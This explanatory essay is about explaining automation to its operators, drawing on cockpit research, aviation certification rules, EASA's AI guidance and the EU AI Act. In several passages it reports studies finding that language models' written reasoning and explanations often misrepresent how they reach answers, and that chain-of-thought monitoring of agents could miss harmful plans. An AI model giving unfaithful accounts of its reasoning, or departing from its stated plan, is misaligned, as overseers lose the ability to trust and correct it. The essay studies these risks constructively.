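*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists questions that prompt people to seek an explanation, including "How do I avoid the failure modes?" and one of Wiener's, "What will it do next?" The paper recommends measuring users' satisfaction separately from their mental models and performance, because a satisfying explanation can leave someone with a poor understanding of the system.

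*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) adapts Endsley's levels of situation awareness to explainable AI, as Chen and colleagues had done for agents. In both versions, the first two levels cover what the system is doing and why, and the third covers what it will do next. SAFE-AI adds to the third level what the system would do in a similar situation and what would have to change to produce a different result.

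In these terms, the feature attribution for Hanover belongs at level 2 and the counterfactual at level 3. Chen's model starts with the information an agent has, while Sanneman and Shah start with what the person needs for the task. They propose testing an explanation by asking users about the AI's behaviour and checking whether their answers are correct. Their framework helps designers notice when a kind of explanation is missing, but it is a proposal and does not show that adding it improves performance.

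### Intent, changes of state and limits

Cockpit research suggests that designers should show what a system is set to do next, signal changes in its state, teach its limits, test it with unusual cases and help people predict its behaviour. Each of these is harder with systems that learn from data, which may have no list of modes to display or teach. Airlines train pilots on each type of aircraft and authorities license them, but many people start using an AI assistant with no instruction. An update can also change a model's behaviour without changing how the screen looks. A working mode annunciation shows the autopilot's actual mode, but a language model's written reasons may not match the process that produced its answer.

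**AI systems should show what they intend to do.** The closest evidence is Procter and colleagues' finding that marking the relevant aircraft helped controllers spot an agent's poor judgement. For an AI agent that carries out a long task with software tools, a written plan could help a supervisor do the same. But the agent may not follow its plan, so the supervisor also needs a record of what it did. Showing each planned step beside the action taken would make departures easier to notice. Cho and colleagues' tables of states could also help flag an unusual sequence of actions.

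**AI systems should signal changes of state.** If a system has no modes, the most important change may be in its reliability on the current case. The best evidence that signalling this helps is McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, in which pilots used a neural network that displayed its changing confidence.

An update to the model is another change of state, and it can affect explanations as well as answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes comparing how faithful a model's written reasoning is before and after post-training, the training that follows its initial training. A developer could use that comparison to learn whether the reasons had become less trustworthy, but someone would still have to tell the users.

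Users need to be taught an AI system's limits. In the Hamburg scenario, the researchers had told the pilots about the relevant limit less than two hours earlier, but six of the eight who saw only recommendations still overlooked traffic. A general statement made during an introduction is easy to forget when a specific recommendation appears. A reminder beside the recommendation might work better, though the experiment did not test one.

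In a study of AI writing assistants by Rismani and colleagues, learning how the assistant worked made people accept more of its flawed suggestions. Research on cars had suggested that this kind of knowledge helps, since drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, are better at overriding it than those who know only how to operate it. People in both groups of the writing study noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and they requested and edited suggestions at similar rates. In interviews, they said they chose suggestions by whether they fitted the sentence or sounded like their own writing.

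The two findings may be compatible. Drivers who know how cruise control works can work out fairly directly when to brake, but writers who know how a language model produces text cannot work out from that which sentence contains an error. Teaching people about an AI system is therefore more likely to help if it covers the kinds of output to check and includes practice at checking them.

### Can people predict what the system will do?

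Hoffman and colleagues recommend a prediction task as a quick test of a user's mental model. The researcher shows the user some test cases and asks what the AI will do in each, how confident the user is, and why. A confident wrong prediction reveals a misunderstanding that a satisfaction rating would miss. Sarter and Woods had earlier asked pilots a similar question: which annunciations they expected during take-off. Hoffman and colleagues advise combining the prediction task with other tests, because people can run a system well while misunderstanding it.

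The task can also test the explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A user would then expect it to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the user about the model.

To measure this, researchers compare how accurately an observer predicts the model with and without its explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

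normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, it adds 6 of the 30 percentage points available, a normalised gain of 20%. A negative result means the explanation made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, in tasks such as predicting heart disease or whether an employee would resign. The models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The explanations therefore contain some information about how a model decides.

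The explanations can also be badly misleading. Between 5% and 15% of them led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

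The observers in this study were other language models, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a much older model, would answer yes-or-no questions.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

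This is a normalised gain of about 5%, small enough to be chance in a study of this size. Confidence rose much more, although some of that rise may have come from considering the same question twice. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the new question, but did harm when someone abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail.

#### Do written reasons match how the answer was produced?

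Another way to test written reasons is to check whether the answer depends on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual steps in the written reasoning of 16 models and found that in most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was specially trained to reason, was an exception, with 74% to 88% of its steps necessary on five of six tasks.

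A step can be true even if the model didn't need it, because a model may be able to answer an easy question without writing anything down. But if the answer doesn't depend on the steps, an operator who reads them and finds no fault has only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

This matters especially for supervising AI agents, because some safety methods rely on reading an agent's reasoning to catch a harmful plan before the agent acts. Mayne and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they used models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. Their finding gives such monitoring some support, but it would still miss plans that the written reasoning does not reveal.

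Operators have little published information for judging this risk. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests of whether written reasoning is faithful. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods. Google DeepMind has published separate research on the subject but does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports. A company choosing between agents therefore has no standard figure to compare.

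### Why unusual cases matter

Zhang, Feger and colleagues built known kinds of trouble into their test, as Sarter and Woods did. They worked with four other pilots to design one scenario in which the system would do well, one in which pilots might disagree with it, and one in which its advice had a hidden flaw.

Only the Hamburg closure showed how the system's recommendations could mislead pilots. In the first two scenarios, all but three of the 64 decisions matched the top recommendation, and pilots without any AI mostly chose the same airports, so those scenarios alone would have made the recommendations look harmless.

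How much written explanations help also depends on whether the case is routine or unusual. Mayne and colleagues used routine decisions based on short lists of facts, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests. In the 2026 study, explanations from a small and a large model did not help any of five observer models. After training to improve them, the explanations helped weak observers, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which made strong observers less accurate. Operators most need an explanation when a system behaves strangely, and this evidence suggests that a language model's own account may be least useful then.

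Rushby's search for mismatches needs a short list of rules, so the developer of a learned system has to rely more on choosing difficult cases. Some of these cases can come from incident reports, but the reports cannot include a failure that nobody has noticed.

### Is tested reliability more important than explanation?

Some researchers and operators would prioritize making systems work over explaining them. According to Mueller and colleagues, MYCIN's developers expected that doctors would simply follow its advice once experts had tested and certified the system. The four pilots interviewed in 2021 did want explanations, but they worried much more about AI that could not cope with a complicated flight. One had tried a research prototype and said he would have thrown a human co-pilot like it off the flight deck.

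Clancey (2019), who had worked on AI explanation for four decades, said in a panel talk that adding an explanation module to the 737 MAX would not have prevented its crashes. He blamed inadequate design, certification and training. Experiments in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone also suggest that a better explanation may achieve less than a more accurate system.

The main reply is that a reliability figure describes the cases that were tested, while an operator has to decide about the present one. A diversion system could choose well thousands of times when a single aircraft needs an airport, and still choose badly when an airport closes and many aircraft must divert at once. Further testing might reveal this, but the pilot benefits only if the developer fixes the fault or tells the pilot about it. Test results can also be good explanations. A note saying "Tested only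 on single-aircraft diversions" would give the pilot a reason to ask about traffic at Hanover, and it doesn't depend on the system describing its own reasoning truthfully.

Explanations can also make a system more reliable before anyone uses it. Clancey recalled that MYCIN's developers used its explanations every day to refine its medical rules. He objected to treating explanation as a separate part that engineers can add at the end. He wanted them to study the whole job first, including who else is involved and whether the person has seconds or weeks to decide. A planner with a week can question an AI system about its assumptions and run other cases through it, but a pilot with a few seconds has to rely on what the developers tested and what the pilot learned before the flight.

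## What do regulators require a system to make clear?

Regulators decide whether an aircraft may carry passengers, so they can require clearer automation, while researchers can only recommend it. Much of regulators' current approach goes back to the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the review that followed the Nagoya accident. The review team came from the FAA, NASA and Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, with advisers from three universities. They read accident reports, pilots' voluntary reports and published research, and met airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. They ran no experiments, so the review shows which problems people reported repeatedly but not how common each one was.

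The team found concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type it examined. Pilots found the vertical modes of the flight management system hardest to understand, yet some airlines taught these modes briefly or not at all and expected crews to learn them while carrying passengers. Some people told the team that pilots need only follow fixed procedures, while others said pilots should learn the principles behind the design. The team supported standard procedures but wanted pilots to know any principle that affects safe use, because pilots who don't know how the automation works will make up their own explanation.

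On human performance, US design standards for airliners mainly covered workload. The team wanted regulators to check whether a cockpit design invites errors, and warned against treating training as a permanent remedy for a poor design. They also wanted manuals and courses to cover the conditions in which an autopilot will disconnect, change mode or fail to engage. By January 1997 Britain's aviation authority was considering the team's 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the UK Parliament.

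Three of the recommendations led to changes in the design rules, though slowly.

| What the team wanted in 1996 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| A new autopilot standard | The FAA revised section 25.1329 in 2006. The display must show current and armed modes, and any automatic change of mode. |
| A modern standard for alerts | The FAA revised section 25.1322 in 2010. |
| A check for errors that the design encourages | Europe adopted section 25.1302 in 2007, and the FAA followed in 2013. |

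### What had improved by 2013?

In 2006 the FAA and an industry safety group began a study to update the 1996 review. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2006), they acknowledged that cockpit design and pilot training had both improved. The FAA's working group on flight deck automation published the resulting report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, in 2013. It drew on observations of normal flights as well as on accidents and voluntary reports.

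Pilots were still confusing modes and making mistakes programming the flight management system. The working group was also worried about pilots' manual flying skills and the growing number of electronic charts and other information systems in the cockpit, both of which had received less attention in 1996. For mode awareness, it recommended better training and procedures in the short term. In the longer term, it wanted designers to reduce the number and complexity of modes and give pilots better feedback when a mode changes. Sarter and Woods had identified much the same needs 20 years earlier.

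The two reports cannot show whether mode confusion had become rarer, because they do not give comparable rates. The new design rules had also had little time to make a difference, since they apply mainly to new designs and airliners stay in service for decades.

### How a manufacturer shows that a mode change is clear

Section 25.1302 covers equipment that pilots use from their seats, and the US and European versions are nearly identical. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks it is meant for. The "operationally relevant" behaviour of the equipment must be predictable and unambiguous, and must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The FAA's guidance addresses Wiener's three questions by explaining that a qualified crew should be able to know what the system is doing and why, and to predict how it will respond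 to their own actions or a change in the situation.

The words "operationally relevant" limit what the manufacturer has to make clear. Pilots need to understand how the computer's logic affects what they must plan or do, but not all of the logic itself. Degani and Heymann make a similar distinction in their user models, but they test it mathematically, whereas under section 25.1302 the manufacturer and the regulator have to agree on it.

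Suppose a manufacturer designs a new airliner that, like the 737-300, leaves vertical speed mode by itself when the airspeed goes out of range. The table shows how the manufacturer might make its case. The questions and evidence are illustrative.

| What section 25.1302 requires | Question about this mode change | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The information needed for the task | Does the display show that the mode has changed? | A description of the design |
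| Clear information, usable in the time available | Do pilots notice the new label during a busy descent? | Trials in a simulator |
| Predictable and unambiguous behaviour | Can pilots say what will trigger the switch, and what the aircraft will do afterwards? | Analysis of the mode logic, then simulator trials |
| A way to intervene | Can pilots choose another mode or take over by hand? | Simulator and flight tests |
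| Help in managing likely errors | If a pilot dials too steep a descent, does the crew find out in time to correct it? | Trials with planned errors |

The manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance on how much evidence each feature needs. A new or complex feature, or one that interacts with many others, needs more. Before approving new cockpit electronics, the FAA also evaluates whether the equipment supports the crew's tasks and decisions, according to the Volpe Center's *Composing the Go-To Human Factors Guide for Flight Deck Enhancements* (2017).

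If the mode change already exists on a certified aircraft, the manufacturer may be able to rely partly on similarity to that aircraft. This saves work, and years of service are evidence of safety, but it can also mean that a new cockpit repeats a design that confuses pilots. Mumaw named the risk of failing certification as one reason manufacturers keep interfaces that pilots are known to misread, so a rule meant to improve displays may discourage manufacturers from replacing them.

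### What changed after the 737 MAX

The Lion Air crew had never been told that MCAS existed, and the system's designers had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction. In 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without simulating the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column and conflicting readings that the fault would have caused. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments account for all the alerts a failure could produce.

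The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how the system works and how it can fail. This description closely fits MCAS, but it also fits many ordinary mode changes, which were rarely kept secret.

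The duty is to inform the regulator, which must then make sure that pilots learn what they need. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required pilots to complete special training, including a simulator session. A simulator session is better evidence of understanding than a paragraph in a manual, because the instructor sees what the pilot does.

The same Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories and help the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737 family has no such system. Congress later exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on the condition that Boeing make other safety improvements, including a way to silence false stall warnings. Supporters of the exemption argued, among other things, that two different alerting systems could confuse pilots who move between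 versions of the 737, while opponents argued that the older system had helped to overload the crews who crashed.

### What EASA would ask of an AI system

Section 25.1302 assumes that someone can predict how equipment will behave, which is harder for a system that learns from data. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation study's description of the link between requirements and implementation in such systems as "statistical rather than deterministic". A trained network that no longer changes can still give the same answer for the same data, but not by rules that a pilot could learn.

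*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) concludes that pilots cannot learn to follow such a system's reasoning from classroom theory, so the system has to explain it to them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has specified in the most detail what that explanation should contain. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sorts AI systems by how much they do and how much authority the person keeps.

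| Level | Role of the AI | EASA's example | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives | Highlighting other traffic | Nothing beyond existing cockpit rules |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Recommending a diversion | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | Carries out assigned tasks | Configuring the aircraft for an approach | Feedback on its decisions and actions |
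| 2B | Works jointly towards a shared goal | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and adjust the plan |
| 3A | Acts alone, with a person able to override it | Drones supervised by one person on the ground | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no user involved | A fully autonomous flight | None during operation |

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for AI that gathers or analyses information without interacting directly with a user or affecting decisions.

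#### Explanations for crews and for engineers

EASA distinguishes two audiences for explanations. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators want a detailed account of how the system works internally so they can find its errors, biases and limits. For example, feature scores could show an engineer that a diversion tool gives too much weight to runway condition. Pilots and controllers want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done.

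For crews, the concept paper sets objectives on four matters:

- **Content.** The user should be able to comprehend the explanation and use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the factors it analysed, the sources of its data and any trade-off it made between cost and risk.
- **Detail.** This should depend on the task, the situation and the user's expertise. Urgent situations need short explanations, and users should be able to ask for more.
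- **Timing.** If an action affects the flight, the crew should hear about it first. EASA's example is a system that can lower the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. In an emergency the explanation may have to wait.
- **Validity.** The manufacturer should ensure that each explanation is valid.

The system should also warn the user when it is operating in unsafe conditions, and training should cover what to do about such warnings.

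The objective on content matches what many pilots in the Hamburg study wanted to know. A list of the factors the system analysed could have let them notice that traffic was not among them. The objective on validity is a single sentence, with no specific method for demonstrating that a system meets it. It may be the hardest objective to meet for a system that writes its reasons in ordinary language, because those reasons may not match how the system reached its answer.

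EASA's concept paper suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, and that users with little trust may want more. This may describe what people ask for, but as design advice it is hard to reconcile with the research on automation bias, because people who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss its mistakes. A designer who followed the advice literally could remove the information that would have corrected their trust.

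Under its 2024 paper, EASA would also initially accept no learned components in the most safety-critical functions, so safety does not depend entirely on its explanation objectives.

### Where the rules stand

The concept paper is guidance. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for formal specifications, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. One aim is AI that is "technically reliable and operationally understandable", as quoted by Bailey (2025) in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which would apply the general framework to particular areas such as aircraft design. The related industry standard, ED-324, had a target date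 of December 2026.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposed issue covers Level 3, where humans are less involved and the user may be somewhere else or absent altogether.

Manufacturers are already developing tools before the rules are final. Ryan describes a cockpit tool by Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. Kairós says the pilot can trace the tool's reasoning and remains the decision-maker. EASA chose the tool as one of ten finalists in a competition, but that is not certification.

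The FAA has gone less far than EASA on explanation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes both agencies' documents on certifying AI as initial guidance. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours working within existing aviation rules and introducing AI step by step. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning, and warns against describing AI as if it were a person. EASA, by contrast, uses the terms "teaming" and "collaboration". A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to speak up when something is wrong, as Norman's first officer would have done. Under the FAA's approach, a manufacturer of a cockpit AI system would still have to satisfy section 25.1302.

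### The EU AI Act and its limited reach into aircraft

The European Union's AI Act is a general law that places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation or person using a system under their own authority, so in aviation it would usually be the airline, not the pilot. Each system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight.

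Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a modest goal, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias prevented only some of their errors.

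These duties do not yet apply. In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to amendments that postpone the high-risk duties, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as AI safety components in water or electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

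Even then, Articles 13 and 14 will not bind aircraft manufacturers directly. Aviation law governs aircraft, and under Article 108 the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as the response to those requirements. Cars are in a similar position under their own safety law. The Act will affect a control room operator at a water company directly, but a pilot only through whatever rules EASA finally adopts.

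*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows how the agency connects the two sets of rules. It lists the Act's articles on transparency and oversight beside EASA's own objectives, which include assessing whether AI will cause people to lose skills. Bainbridge raised that concern in 1983, but neither Article 13 nor Article 14 mentions it.

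### Does any rule require proof that operators understand?

Section 25.1302 comes closest among the design rules, because the manufacturer has to show that trained pilots can do their work with the equipment. But the rule sets no minimum number of pilots and no pass rate. Suppose that one airline pilot in ten would misunderstand a certain mode change. If the manufacturer tries it on six randomly chosen pilots, the chance that none of them misunderstands it is:

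0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The trial would therefore miss the problem more often than not. It would need 29 pilots for a 95% chance of including at least one who misunderstands, and it would still have to reveal the misunderstanding.

US licensing rules require airline pilots to pass an oral or written examination on their understanding of the aircraft's systems, as well as a simulator check. But an examiner can ask about only a few of an autopilot's hundred or more rules, and the 1996 team complained that courses often trained pilots just to pass the check. The experienced pilots Sarter and Woods studied had all qualified on the 737-300 despite the gaps in their understanding.

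The newer AI rules are more strongly worded but don't require stronger proof. EASA says users should be able to comprehend an explanation, and Article 14 requires a design that enables people to understand the system. A manufacturer could meet either with a sensible design and a small trial. None of these rules requires anyone to find out whether pilots still understand the automation after a year of ordinary flying, when they may have forgotten the exceptions they learned in training. A regulator could check this by having the manufacturer describe a few situations to a sample of airline pilots and record how many correctly predict what the aircraft will do.
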